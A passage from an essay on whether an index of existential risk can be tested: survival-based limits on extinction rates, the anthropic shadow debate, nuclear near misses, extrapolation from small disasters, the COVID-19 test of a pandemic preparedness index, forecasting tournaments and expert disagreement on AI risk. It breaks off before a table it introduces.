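| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

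These are upper limits, and the true rate could be far lower. Even 1 in 87,000 a year is only about 0.1 percent a century. The tournament's estimate for natural extinction, 0.004 percent by 2100, is roughly one in two million a year, which is below every limit in the table.

The last row needs some care, because the genus survived while several of its species died out. Fossils suggest that the median human-like species lasted between 620,000 and 970,000 years. If the extinction rate for such species was constant, it was about one in a million a year. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used this as one of several checks. They also counted 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, or about one every 30 million years, a rate also far below the limits.

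The method is especially useful because it doesn't require a list of dangers. The limit covers every natural process that could have killed off early humans, including any that scientists have yet to discover. The survival record therefore shows the largest allowance an index could reasonably make for unknown natural dangers.

Humanity's long survival does not set the same limit on the risk from human-made dangers. The limit applies only to risks that have stayed level or fallen over the species' history, and nuclear weapons have existed for only a small part of it. By the same one-in-ten standard, surviving 81 years with nuclear weapons rules out a constant extinction risk above about 2.8 percent a year. Surviving five years with a new technology rules out only risks above 37 percent a year, so it would take a very long time for this method to give an index maker reassurance about AI.

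Some dangers are only partly natural, such as a new disease that comes from an animal and then spreads through air travel, or a small asteroid strike that a government mistakes for a nuclear attack. Humanity's past survival still gives a baseline for these dangers. Anyone who claims that natural disease has a one-in-1,000 chance of ending humanity each year must also believe that modern conditions have made it at least 14 times more dangerous, or 870 times if the strictest limit is right.

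Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that human-made risks are probably greater than natural ones. They take President Kennedy's lower estimate of the odds of war in 1962, one in three, and suppose that one nuclear war in a thousand would end humanity. That gives an extinction risk of 1 in 3,000 for the year, more than four times the loosest natural limit. If the odds of war were instead 1 percent, as McGeorge Bundy estimated, the risk would be 1 in 100,000, below both limits from the 200,000-year record. The calculation therefore does not establish their conclusion, though it may well be right.

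### The anthropic shadow

Nobody can find their own species' extinction in the historical record, because only survivors can look. This bias is called an observation selection effect. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that it makes people underestimate the risk of the very worst disasters.

In their example, 200 planets like Earth each have a 50 percent chance of a huge volcanic eruption over a million years, and the inhabitants survive an eruption one time in ten. About 100 planets have an eruption, and ten of those remain inhabited. Together with the 100 planets that had no eruption, that leaves 110 inhabited planets. Only ten of the 110, or one in 11, have had an eruption, although the true chance was 50 percent, which is 5.5 times higher.

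In general, if P is the chance of the disaster and Q the chance of surviving it, the true risk exceeds the survivors' record by a factor of

(1 − P + PQ) / Q

The factor grows without limit as Q approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people should have "no confidence" in estimates based on history for events that would certainly kill everyone. On this view, the sceptic's third premise fails completely for such events, because people would find no extinction in their past however high the risk had been.

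### Why survival still counts as evidence

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts that survivors of dangerous worlds see too few disasters. But survival is also evidence that the world is not very dangerous, and Thomas shows that the two effects cancel out.

Suppose, for example, that there are two kinds of planet, equally common at first. The chance of an eruption every million years is one in two on the dangerous kind and one in 11 on the safer kind. As before, the inhabitants survive an eruption one time in ten. After 11 million years, the people of one planet find exactly one eruption in their past and want to know which kind of planet they live on.

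| | Dangerous planets | Safer planets |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Still inhabited after 11 million years | 139 | 39,100 |
| Still inhabited, with exactly one past eruption | 54 | 3,855 |

Among the dangerous planets that are still inhabited, 39 percent have exactly one past eruption, compared with 10 percent of the safer ones. By itself, that difference would make a dangerous planet more likely, which is the effect that Ćirković and colleagues describe. But about 280 times as many safer planets are still inhabited, so a planet with this record is about 72 times likelier to be one of the safer ones. The odds would be exactly the same if eruptions never killed anyone, so the inhabitants can judge their danger from their record without correcting for the fact that they survived.

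Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies Earth's geology. The Martian would exist whatever happened on Earth, so no selection effect applies. It can therefore use the long absence of fatal eruptions as evidence that they are rare. A human who knows the same facts has the same evidence, even though the human could not have been around to find a record of fatal eruptions.

People who find the anthropic shadow convincing often think of a fishing net. A net with six-inch holes can't catch small fish, so an empty net is no evidence about whether the pond has any. Thomas replies that this is true only if the size of the holes doesn't depend on which fish are in the pond. If someone had designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, the large holes would be good evidence that there were no small ones. Humanity's existence is like the second net, because it depended on how dangerous the planet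 was.

*Against Anthropic Shadow* (Crisford 2022) describes a player who picks one of two guns at random. One fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. The player pulls the trigger, survives, and must play again. Someone who thinks survival carries no information about which gun was picked should be willing to swap guns. But always swapping gives the player about one chance in 1,000 of surviving both rounds, while keeping the same gun gives about an even chance.

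The same reasoning applies to the Cold War. In *Anthropics made easy?*, Armstrong says that five of the seven people he asked at or around an effective altruism conference wrongly denied that surviving the Cold War was evidence of its being less dangerous. In *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math*, Taylor (2023) works through an example in which the Cold War had either a 99 percent or a 10 percent chance of causing extinction, with each equally likely beforehand. The chance of survival was 1 percent in the first case and 90 percent in the second, so after survival the odds are 90 to 1 in favor of the lower danger.

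Taylor checked this against the two standard rules for reasoning about one's own existence. Under the self-sampling assumption, people reason as if they were randomly chosen from all the observers in their world. Under the self-indication assumption, they also treat worlds with more observers as more likely to begin with. The two rules often give different results, but here both give 90 to 1. The example needs only one inhabited world, so the result does not depend on imagining thousands of planets.

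This does not mean that the Cold War was safe. The odds of 90 to 1 compare two extreme possibilities, and even the less dangerous one was a 10 percent chance of extinction.

Crisford finds that the anthropic shadow would hold if there were a great many inhabited planets and people compared themselves only with observers at the same point in their own planet's history. Some observers would then reach that point however dangerous planets were, so people could infer nothing about the danger from their own existence. Crisford objects that this choice of comparison group is arbitrary and hard even to define outside a toy example. A commenter on the post replied that people can see only the worlds that still have observers, and should therefore take their own existence as given in the calculation. Thomas rejects that step because it discards the evidence that survival provides.

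Turchin (2022), in *A Pin and a Balloon*, still defends the effect. He estimates that in most plausible cases it reduces how long Earth will remain habitable by one to two orders of magnitude, which would still leave at least millions of years. He worries more that a natural catastrophe may be overdue, so that a small human action could set it off. If Thomas is right, people have no special reason to think a catastrophe is overdue.

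The underlying theory remains unsettled. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) proposes that people take account of both their own existence and their selection from a pool of possible observers. Burock (2025), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, argues that observers are not special here and that ordinary methods for uncertain selection are enough. Thomas concedes that his analysis relies on a contested choice about when people should match their beliefs to known chances. His case is still stronger, because ignoring the evidence of survival leads to bad bets such as swapping the guns.

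### Which records the dispute affects

The dispute matters little for the upper limit on the risk of natural extinction. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues allowed for the time humans needed to develop language, science or any other ability required to study their past. In their simplest model, this raises the limit by less than a factor of two, however slowly such abilities tend to develop. If extinction were very likely, the few species that survived long enough to do science would have developed it unusually early, so their histories would be short, while humanity's is long.

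In their models, the limit fails only if science takes a nearly fixed time of about 200,000 years to develop, with almost no chance of arriving early. They find this implausible because modern behaviour such as symbolic art became widespread in Europe and western Asia about 45,000 years ago, but there are signs of it in parts of Africa from 164,000 years ago. Thomas argues that even a fixed time would not matter, since surviving it would itself be evidence of a low extinction rate.

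The anthropic shadow, if it exists, would mainly distort records found on Earth. Supervolcanoes are the clearest case, because nobody can look for their traces elsewhere. For asteroids, telescope surveys now provide better evidence than old craters, and the Moon's craters provide a separate record, although they are hard to date. Ćirković and colleagues thought the shadow was visible in a plot of Earth's craters, which showed no very large recent ones. But large impacts are so rare that a short recent period would probably contain none even without a shadow. A commenter on the online post *Anthropic shadow, or the dark dusk of disaster* replotted the data and found even less sign of the pattern.

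The effect would be greatest for disasters that nobody could survive, such as the feared runaway reactions in particle colliders. Physicists had argued that cosmic rays have struck the Earth and Moon at higher energies for 4.5 billion years without harm. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, objected that observers would find themselves on an intact planet however common such disasters were. They used the date of Earth's formation instead. If such disasters were common, most surviving observers would live on planets that formed early, but Earth formed some 9 billion years after the Big Bang. They concluded that the disasters come at least 2.5 billion years apart on average. Thomas calculates that survival alone supports a stronger limit of 4.5 billion years, so Tegmark and Bostrom discarded good evidence in trying to avoid the bias.

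Nuclear war is different because it would probably leave survivors. If it had a 1 percent chance of killing everyone, Q would be 0.99, and for a war with a 50 percent chance of happening, the formula from Ćirković and colleagues would put the distortion at half a percent. A commenter in the online discussion *nuclear war anthropics* argues that the effect could be larger even without extinction, guessing that a war that killed a billion people would leave a tenth as many people interested in such questions. But survivors would rebuild, and Taylor relays Michael Vassar's observation that if nuclear war were very likely and rarely killed everyone, most people who ever studied the subject would live after the first one and would find its traces. The absence of any such war since 1945 is therefore ordinary evidence about the risk.

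## Testing an index without an extinction to observe

Humanity's survival rules out only very high estimates of risk, so testing an index requires events that do happen. False alarms, small disasters, pandemics and forecasts that come due within a few years can all expose a bad index, but using them to show that a probability of extinction is right is much harder.

### Near misses

Insurers have a milder version of this problem, because the disasters that could ruin them are rare. *Counterfactual Disaster Risk Analysis* (Woo, 2018) proposes that they also study disasters that almost happened. For each past event, the analyst works out what small change would have turned it into a disaster and how likely that change was. This produces a list of possible losses with their probabilities, and combining the lists from many events gives a much longer record than history provides.

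In December 1994, Algerian hijackers planned to fly a passenger jet into the Eiffel Tower. An informant told French intelligence about the plan, and commandos stormed the plane. Woo estimates at least a 10 percent chance that the informant would have failed, so his record of terrorist losses would count the plot as about a tenth of an attack on the tower. An ordinary record omits it. Because nothing hit the tower, airlines did not change their rules on hijacking, and less than seven years later hijackers flew airliners into the World Trade Center.

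Woo and Johnson, in *Stochastic Modeling of Possible Pasts to Illuminate Future Risk*, similarly argue that the world would have been better prepared for COVID-19 if people in 2015 had imagined a worse version of MERS, another coronavirus disease. Both examples look more persuasive in hindsight, because an analyst in 1994 could have imagined hundreds of worse outcomes for that year's events, and most of them have still not happened.

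Near misses are good evidence when something fixes the ratio of misses to hits. Beard and colleagues give the example of asteroids of a certain size that have a 0.4 percent chance of hitting the Earth each year. There is a 67 percent chance that none hits in a century, in which case the impact record alone would suggest no danger. Counting close passes can correct this. A target ten times as wide as the Earth has a hundred times the area, so if we ignore gravity, about a hundred asteroids cross it for every one that hits the Earth. Forty crossings in a century therefore imply 0.4 impacts, which matches the true rate of 0.4 percent a year.

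There is no such geometry for nuclear war. Lewis, Williams and colleagues (2014), in *Too Close for Comfort*, describe 13 incidents between 1962 and 2002 in which states came close to using nuclear weapons. In November 1979, American warning staff mistook an exercise tape for a real attack. A faulty computer chip caused another alarm seven months later, and in 1995 the Russians mistook a research rocket for a missile. Lewis and colleagues conclude that the world has been lucky, and that individuals several times prevented disaster by disobeying protocol. By contrast, Tertrais (2017), in *“On the brink”—really?*, examined 37 alleged crises and 12 technical incidents and concluded that the people in charge of the weapons were nearly always careful, and that the incidents came less close to nuclear war than others claim.

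If each of the 13 incidents had a 50 percent chance of ending in nuclear use, the odds against all 13 ending safely were about 8,000 to 1. If each had a 10 percent chance, the probability that all would end safely was 25 percent, and if each had a 1 percent chance, it was 88 percent. The record is therefore strong evidence against 50 percent, but only weak evidence for 1 percent over 10 percent. Spread over 81 years, those two figures imply yearly risks of 0.16 and 1.6 percent. These calculations treat the incidents as independent, which they were not, since four of them took place in October and November 1962.

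Counting near misses adds almost nothing unless the analyst knows how close each one came. Sandberg's method gave a risk of 1.2 percent a year from 81 years of peace alone. The same method applied in two steps gives a 17 percent chance of an incident each year and a 6.7 percent chance that an incident ends in nuclear use, which multiply to 1.1 percent. A longer list of incidents would raise the first figure and, because all of them ended safely, lower the second in about the same proportion.

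Hellman compares each year to the toss of a coin that may be weighted, and a near miss to a coin that teeters on its edge before it falls. Such a toss gives more information than one that lands flat. The useful information about a near miss is what stopped it. An incident stopped by a routine check is evidence that the safeguards work, while one that stopped only because a particular person was on duty is evidence of danger.

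The best-known case is hard to classify. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that it was a false alarm. Someone who agrees with Tertrais would count careful officers among the safeguards, while someone who agrees with Lewis and colleagues would call Petrov's presence luck. Which view fits depends on how many other officers would have made the same decision. If 99 in 100 would have, the alarm had a 1 percent chance of going further, and if only half would have, the chance was 50 percent. Armed forces could estimate the share in simulators, although they would probably keep the results secret. *Less Hollywood more car crash*, by the Cambridge research centre CRASSH, accepts that cool heads tend to prevail, but points out that even a small chance of failure adds up when near misses are frequent.

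An online post, *What we could learn from the frequency of near-misses*, takes the missing ratio of close calls to accidents from other fields, where it is about 100 to 1. At that ratio, 13 incidents would give a 12 percent chance of at least one nuclear war. The post assumes many more incidents than we know of and concludes that a war was very likely. With 300 incidents, the chance of avoiding war would have been only 5 percent. But the absence of war is also evidence that this ratio does not hold for nuclear forces.

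Bennett, writing in a Johns Hopkins APL volume, notes that the study of incidents has made anaesthesia much safer. Doctors see enough near misses and bad outcomes to compare them, and hardly anyone causes the outcomes on purpose. States, by contrast, have strong reasons to hide nuclear close calls, which could badly distort an index. The list by Lewis and colleagues contains three incidents from the 1980s, three from the 1990s and one from the following decade. An index based on it would show the danger falling, perhaps only because governments had not yet released the later documents.

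The danger could also change in ways that no count of incidents would reveal. A commenter on the online post *The chance of accidental nuclear war has been going down* accepts that warning systems have probably become more reliable, but argues that China's adoption of launch on warning, which means firing before the enemy's missiles land, raises the risk by at least half. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, describe 14 ways a nuclear war could start, and a false alarm is evidence about only some of them.

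### Smaller disasters

Small disasters are common enough to count. If their sizes follow a regular pattern, an analyst can extend the pattern to a disaster that kills everyone, but this may mean going far beyond the data. In titotal's extrapolation from terrorist attacks, the pattern held across about three powers of ten in the number of deaths, and titotal had to extend it across seven more.

If N is the number of attacks that kill at least x people, a power law says that

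log₁₀ N = k − a·s

where s is log₁₀ x, and k and a are constants that the analyst fits to the data. On a graph with logarithmic scales, this is a straight line. Subtracting a small extra term, 0.03·s², bends the line slightly downwards. The table shows how far the bent line falls below the straight one.

| Deaths, at least | The straight line is higher by a factor of |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.07 |
| 100 | 1.3 |
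| 1,000 | 1.9 |
| 1 million | 12 |
| 10 billion | 1,000 |

Data on attacks with up to a thousand deaths could not reliably reveal the bend. If the straight line predicts four attacks that kill at least a thousand people, the bent line predicts about two. An analyst who counted two would have no good reason to reject the straight line, because there would be a 24 percent chance of seeing two or fewer if it were correct. Yet the two lines' predictions for an attack that kills everyone differ by a factor of a thousand.

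The slope is a bigger problem than the bend. Titotal reports that the exponent of the terrorism data varied between 1.5 and 3 over the period studied. Across seven powers of ten, that difference changes the estimate by a factor of about 30 billion.

For pandemics, even the general shape of the curve is in doubt. Beard and colleagues report that researchers have assumed a power law for deaths from biological attacks, but an exponential distribution, which falls much faster, for deaths from influenza pandemics. Suppose that one pandemic in ten kills at least ten million people. Under a power law in which pandemics ten times deadlier are ten times rarer, one in 1,000 kills at least a billion. Under an exponential distribution, only one in 10¹⁰⁰ does, and only one in 100,000 kills 50 million people, as the influenza of 1918 probably did. The historical record is therefore enough to rule out a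 curve that falls much too fast, but not to choose between the slower ones.

Wars raise a further difficulty, because what kills people may change as wars get larger. The Second World War killed about 3 percent of humanity through combat, massacre, disease and famine. A large nuclear war might kill most of its victims by darkening the sky and ruining harvests, and no past war provides data on that. The curve could turn upwards once a war is large enough to cause a nuclear winter. It could later turn steeply downwards, because the last survivors, on remote islands for example, would be the hardest to kill.

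Smaller disasters are more useful for catching bad models than for estimating the chance of extinction. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, recommend checking whether a model's predictions for smaller, more common disasters match the number that occur. The makers of an index could publish how many epidemics with at least 10,000 deaths they expect in the next ten years, and withdraw their model if the forecast was far off. This is a fair test, but two models could pass it and still give chances of extinction that differ a thousandfold, as the straight and bent lines do.

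### A pandemic as a trial

COVID-19 was close to a full test of the Global Health Security Index, which rated countries' readiness for epidemics. The index scored each country out of 100, based on 140 questions. The United States came first with 83.5 and the United Kingdom second with 77.9. In late February 2020, President Trump cited the ranking as evidence that the United States was ready.

By June 2020, both countries were among the worst hit, along with Sweden, which had ranked seventh. Jamaica and Fiji, which had ranked 147th and 168th, had virtually eliminated the virus. *Should policy makers trust composite indices?* compares the index with data from Worldometer, a website that collects official figures on cases and deaths. Only 20 of 178 countries were within 20 places of their position on the index. A random ranking would put about 39 countries that close, so the index did worse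 than chance.

Critics suggested several causes. Some indicators could score only 0 or 100 while others used the whole range, which gave the indicators uneven influence. Other critics wanted the index to include political leadership and experience of earlier epidemics. *Should policy makers trust composite indices?* considers the defence that politicians failed to use the capabilities their countries had. It rejects this as a full explanation, because the governments presented their decisions as based on evidence and the index was supposed to cover the relevant facts.

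But raw death counts from the first months were a poor test of the index. COVID-19 is far more dangerous to old people, and rich countries have older populations. Rich countries also record more of their deaths. Suppose 10 percent of people are infected in a well-prepared country with an old population, and 1 percent of those die, while 30 percent are infected in an unprepared country with a young population, and 0.2 percent of those die. The well-prepared country would lose 0.1 percent of its population, and the unprepared one 0.06 percent.

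| Deaths per million people | Prepared country | Unprepared country |
|---|---|---|
| Actual | 1,000 | 600 |
| Recorded, if officials count 90 percent and 20 percent of them | 900 | 120 |
| Actual, if both had the prepared country's age structure | 1,000 | 3,000 |

The prepared country records 7.5 times as many deaths per person, although it did three times better at preventing infection. In *BMJ Global Health* in 2023, Jorge Ledesma and colleagues corrected for both problems by using estimates of excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number that would normally have occurred, and adjusting for the age of each population. Countries with higher scores then tended to have lower death rates.

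This is better evidence than the early comparisons, and it suggests that the index did measure something useful. But by then everyone knew that the index had done badly on the raw figures. The corrections are sensible, yet a sceptic could say that researchers who look long enough will usually find some adjustment that favours an index. The makers could avoid this dispute by stating in advance which outcome would count as a failure.

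The trial also compared countries, whereas an index of existential risk would give one figure for the whole world. The pandemic would count as a single event in testing such an index, however many countries it reached. If one index had put the chance of such a pandemic in 2020 at 1 percent and another at 3 percent, its arrival would favour the higher figure by only 3 to 1. COVID-19 also killed fewer than one person in 200, so it can't show which countries would keep their farms and power stations running during a far deadlier disease.

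### Checking the parts of a model

Engineers had to estimate the chance of a meltdown in a commercial nuclear reactor before one had ever happened. They used fault trees to find which combinations of broken pumps, valves and generators would let the core overheat, then calculated how likely those combinations were from tests and operating records showing how often each part fails. The American government's *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975, led by Norman Rasmussen, put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year.

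The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so at the rate calculated in 1975 there should have been about one core melt. There have been three major accidents, at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. Three reactors melted down at Fukushima, so five reactors melted down in all. If the 1975 figure were right for every reactor, there would be an 8 percent chance of three or more core melts, but only a 0.4 percent chance of five or more. The evidence against the calculation is therefore weak if each accident counts once and strong if each reactor counts separately.

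The Fukushima meltdowns were not independent, which affects the correct count, because a single tsunami knocked out the plant's backup power. Engineers could have tested each generator thousands of times without learning that the sea could disable them together. Woo notes that an influential seismologist had put the largest possible earthquake in the region at about magnitude 8.2. The actual earthquake was magnitude 9, which releases about 16 times as much energy. A tsunami in 869 had struck the same three prefectures, and Woo thinks that a closer look at it would have cast doubt on the limit. The comparison is not entirely fair to Rasmussen's team, who studied American reactors and not the Soviet design used at Chernobyl.

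The makers of an index could check their risk model in the same way. Laboratories could report how often their staff become infected, armed forces could report how often their warning systems raise false alarms, and astronomers already count asteroids. If the model had one of these rates badly wrong, nobody should trust its total. But even if every rate were right, the model could omit a path to catastrophe, as a model of the generators would if it left out the sea. Accidents eventually exposed such omissions in reactor models.

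### When the calculation itself may be wrong

Fouchier's estimate for his laboratory was so low that the chance of a mistake in it mattered more than the figure itself. Ord and colleagues express this problem with a formula in which X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument behind the estimate is sound:

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

P(X|A), the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound, is the only one of these quantities that a safety report normally provides. Suppose a report puts it at one in a billion, but there is one chance in a thousand that the argument has a serious flaw, and one chance in a thousand that the catastrophe happens if it does. The second half of the formula then comes to one in a million. The true risk is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

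One in a thousand may understate the chance that the report is flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospitals get about 1 to 2 percent of drug doses wrong, although lives depend on them. Serious mistakes also happen in the physical sciences. In 1954, American weapons designers expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to release 4 to 8 megatons. It released 15 because they had left out the contribution of one form of lithium, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

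Ord and colleagues apply the formula to the safety argument for the collider at Brookhaven, which put the risk from one kind of particle at less than two in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps. If each step had one chance in 10,000 of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3 percent, more than a million times the calculated risk. They add that the collider ran for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom found a flaw in the argument. Thomas, who thinks survival does count as evidence, would dispute that flaw, but disagreement between experts gives little reason to trust such a precise figure.

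The formula's weak point is P(X|not A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails. In the example, changing it from one in a thousand to one in a million lowers the total from one in a million to two in a billion. Ord and colleagues concede that people have very little idea what value to use. Another possible objection is that, by this formula, nobody should drop a pencil, since no proof that it is harmless can be certain. Ord and colleagues reply that without any plausible way for the pencil to end the world, not dropping it seems just as likely to cause catastrophe as dropping it, so the two risks cancel out.

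A second, independent argument can reduce the problem. If two such arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is one in a million. Ord and colleagues praise a safety study of the Large Hadron Collider for building its case this way. Physicists argued that any black holes the collider made would evaporate. If they didn't evaporate, they would keep their electric charge, and similar black holes made by cosmic rays would already have proved harmless. If both claims were wrong, the survival of dense stars would still show that black holes able to destroy the Earth quickly do not form, because such black holes would have destroyed those stars long ago.

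In an index, the formula mainly affects the smallest entries, such as those for physics experiments. For tiny risks, almost any mistake means the true figure is higher. A figure of 10 percent for AI could be too high or too low. If the reasoning behind it has a 30 percent chance of failing, the total falls to 7.3 percent when the risk if it fails is 1 percent, and rises to 16 percent when that risk is 30 percent.

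### Forecasts that have come due

Another way to test an index based on a panel's opinions is to check the panellists' answers to questions that resolve soon. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* summarises the results. Both experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress in AI. The table shows the probabilities they had given to what happened.

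| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

All four results reflect the same general improvement in AI, so together they may provide little more evidence than one of them alone, which would favour the experts' view of AI progress over the superforecasters' by between 2 and 4 to 1. If the results were independent, they would favour the experts' view by about 65 to 1. They also concern only how fast AI improves, so someone who predicted every score could still be wrong about whether AI will kill anyone.

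On climate technology, both groups erred in the other direction, and the experts erred more. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual price was $7.50. Overall, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than educated members of the public.

Individual members of both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. The institute explains that many of the questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which suit such rules. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, and the medians may have slightly outperformed the no-change rule, but they did not beat the trend rule. This supports using a panel instead of one expert. The no-change rule also poses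 a possible problem for testing an index, because it would predict no extinction every year and be correct until one happened.

The institute found that the correlations between forecasters' short-term accuracy and their estimates of the various long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Index makers therefore can't cite agreement among accurate forecasters as a reason to prefer a particular figure for extinction. Skill may still matter for long-term questions, since the test used only 38 questions and the forecasters' scores were close together.

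Short-term scores are also a poor measure of skill with small probabilities. A common scoring rule, the Brier score, squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome, so lower scores are better. If an event does not happen, a forecast of 0.1 percent scores 0.000001 and a forecast of 1 percent scores 0.0001, a trivial difference even though the second forecast is ten times higher. A 40 percent forecast of an ordinary event that does not happen scores 0.16, as much as 1,600 of those 1 percent forecasts combined. A forecaster could therefore get an excellent score while being wrong about rare events by a factor of ten.

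More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030, including whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The experts gave this a 9 percent chance and the superforecasters 1 percent. If he has, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1, and if he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91.

### Scoring forecasters against each other

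Reciprocal scoring, which the 2022 tournament used for its distant questions, compares forecasts with other people's forecasts, so they can be scored without waiting for the outcome. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, divide good forecasters into separate teams and pay each person according to how close their answer is to the other team's median. People who expect the other team to try to forecast accurately should do best by trying to do the same.

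Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing may settle on an easy answer. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who must predict how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and who win a prize only if they all agree. They could all say zero, or 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious work. Once they agree on any of these answers, nobody gains by changing theirs alone. But if the others know that one of the three always does the serious work, and expect such work to lead everyone to the same answer, then 500 million is the only stable choice.

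In a June 2021 trial by Karger and colleagues, 1,284 members of the public gave usable answers to ten questions about matters such as the weather, oil prices and COVID-19 cases on 30 June, less than four weeks away. The median error scores (lower is better) were −0.53 for people who competed to match the real outcomes, −0.52 for those who competed to match a panel of superforecasters, and −0.34 for those whose prizes were random. On a second measure, which included how well people stated their uncertainty, the group matching the panel did slightly worse than the group matching real outcomes.

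*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) points out that the experiment's participants were predicting a separate panel of experts, which is not quite the method's intended use, where two groups predict each other.

In August 2020, Karger and colleagues used the full method to have two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimate how many American lives each of 13 policies against COVID-19 would save. The teams did not communicate, but they ranked the policies in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83. Their estimates are hard to check because no one can observe how many people would have died under a policy the government did not adopt. Later studies supported some of the rankings, such as the low ranking of a ban on large gatherings, but found only weak evidence for the stay-at-home order, which the teams had rated the best single policy.

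The forecasters also predicted total deaths, which researchers could check. Their median for 2020 was 280,000, and the actual number was almost 379,000. For 2021 they predicted about 110,000, but almost 317,000 people had died by the end of September, nearly three times the forecast, even though the teams had agreed closely about the policies.

The theory behind the method allows forecasters to agree more closely without becoming more accurate. Karger and colleagues assume that each forecaster receives a noisy signal whose average is the truth. Under that assumption, larger prizes reduce the noise by making people work harder, and the median of many forecasts comes close to the right answer. But if everybody has read the same misleading book, the signals might average 3 percent when the truth is 0.1 percent. Each forecaster's best guess about the others would still be close to 3 percent.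 Larger prizes and more forecasters would bring the group's answer closer to 3 percent, and the organisers would see only that agreement had improved.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that in the 2022 tournament, the fifth of superforecasters who best predicted other people's answers put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.4 percent, while the fifth who predicted them worst put it at 7 percent. Among the experts, the figures were 1.1 and 32 percent. The paper suggests that people who understand their opponents' arguments best are less worried, which would be a reason to trust the lower figures. But the pattern could also arise because many people assume that others think as they do. Someone whose own estimate is close to the typical one would then predict the others' answers better than someone who says 32 percent, regardless of who is right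 about extinction.

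## Whether an index could settle ideological disputes

An index that nobody could fully test might still be useful if people who disagree accepted its figure. Some people think that AI could end humanity within decades, and others call that fear a distraction from lost jobs and misinformation. Supporters of missile defence and supporters of arms control each think the other side's policy makes nuclear war more likely. The hope that measurement could bring such people together rests on three premises:

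1. People disagree about existential risk partly because they have no shared measure of it.
2. They could agree on a method before anyone knew its result.
3. They would change their views once they saw the result.

### What people disagree about

A measure helps most when people disagree about present facts. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) examines the sources of disagreement about AI in interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast. The researchers used several language models to split the guests' arguments into premises and classify each as a current fact, forecast, causal claim, definition or value. They paired optimistic conclusions about existential risk with pessimistic ones from other speakers. The conclusions contradicted each other in 82 percent of the 9,182 pairs, mainly because of different forecasts and causal claims.

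The AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy agree about the current state of AI and that extinction would be unacceptable. LeCun expects people to develop countermeasures to each new danger, as they have with earlier technologies. Yampolskiy thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligent system, and that humanity would get no second chance after a failure.

This finding gives the hope some support, because evidence can change forecasts and causal claims more easily than it can change values. But a risk model consists of forecasts and causal claims, so the makers of an index would have to side with either LeCun or Yampolskiy, and the other would have little reason to accept the result. The finding also calls for caution about values, because speakers left about two fifths of their value premises unstated and the language models had to infer them.

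Some of the disagreement might come from ignorance. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those who knew least about AI safety research were the least worried. Reading about the danger may make people worry, or people who already worry may be more likely to read about it.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried people

Karger and colleagues reported that neither side had materially changed the other's views in the 2022 tournament, and critics blamed a lack of serious engagement. In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute published a more direct test, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues. In this follow-up project on AI, 22 people debated for eight weeks in April and May 2023. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The other eleven were researchers concerned about AI, many of them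 recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study.

All participants answered the same question, with the same horizon and definition. An existential catastrophe meant extinction, or a collapse in which the population stayed below one million or the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The participants debated on an online forum and in video calls, where they had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31.

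By the end, each side could state the other's arguments well, but their estimates had hardly converged. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent, so the medians were still more than 160 times apart, even though both groups were answering the same question. Six of the concerned group lowered their estimates, and three of the six gave the growing political response to AI as their reason.

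The participants' main task was to find cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their estimates. They and the researchers came up with about 250 ideas and made forecasts on the most promising, nearly all of which will resolve by 2030. The table gives each group's median estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100, depending on the answer.

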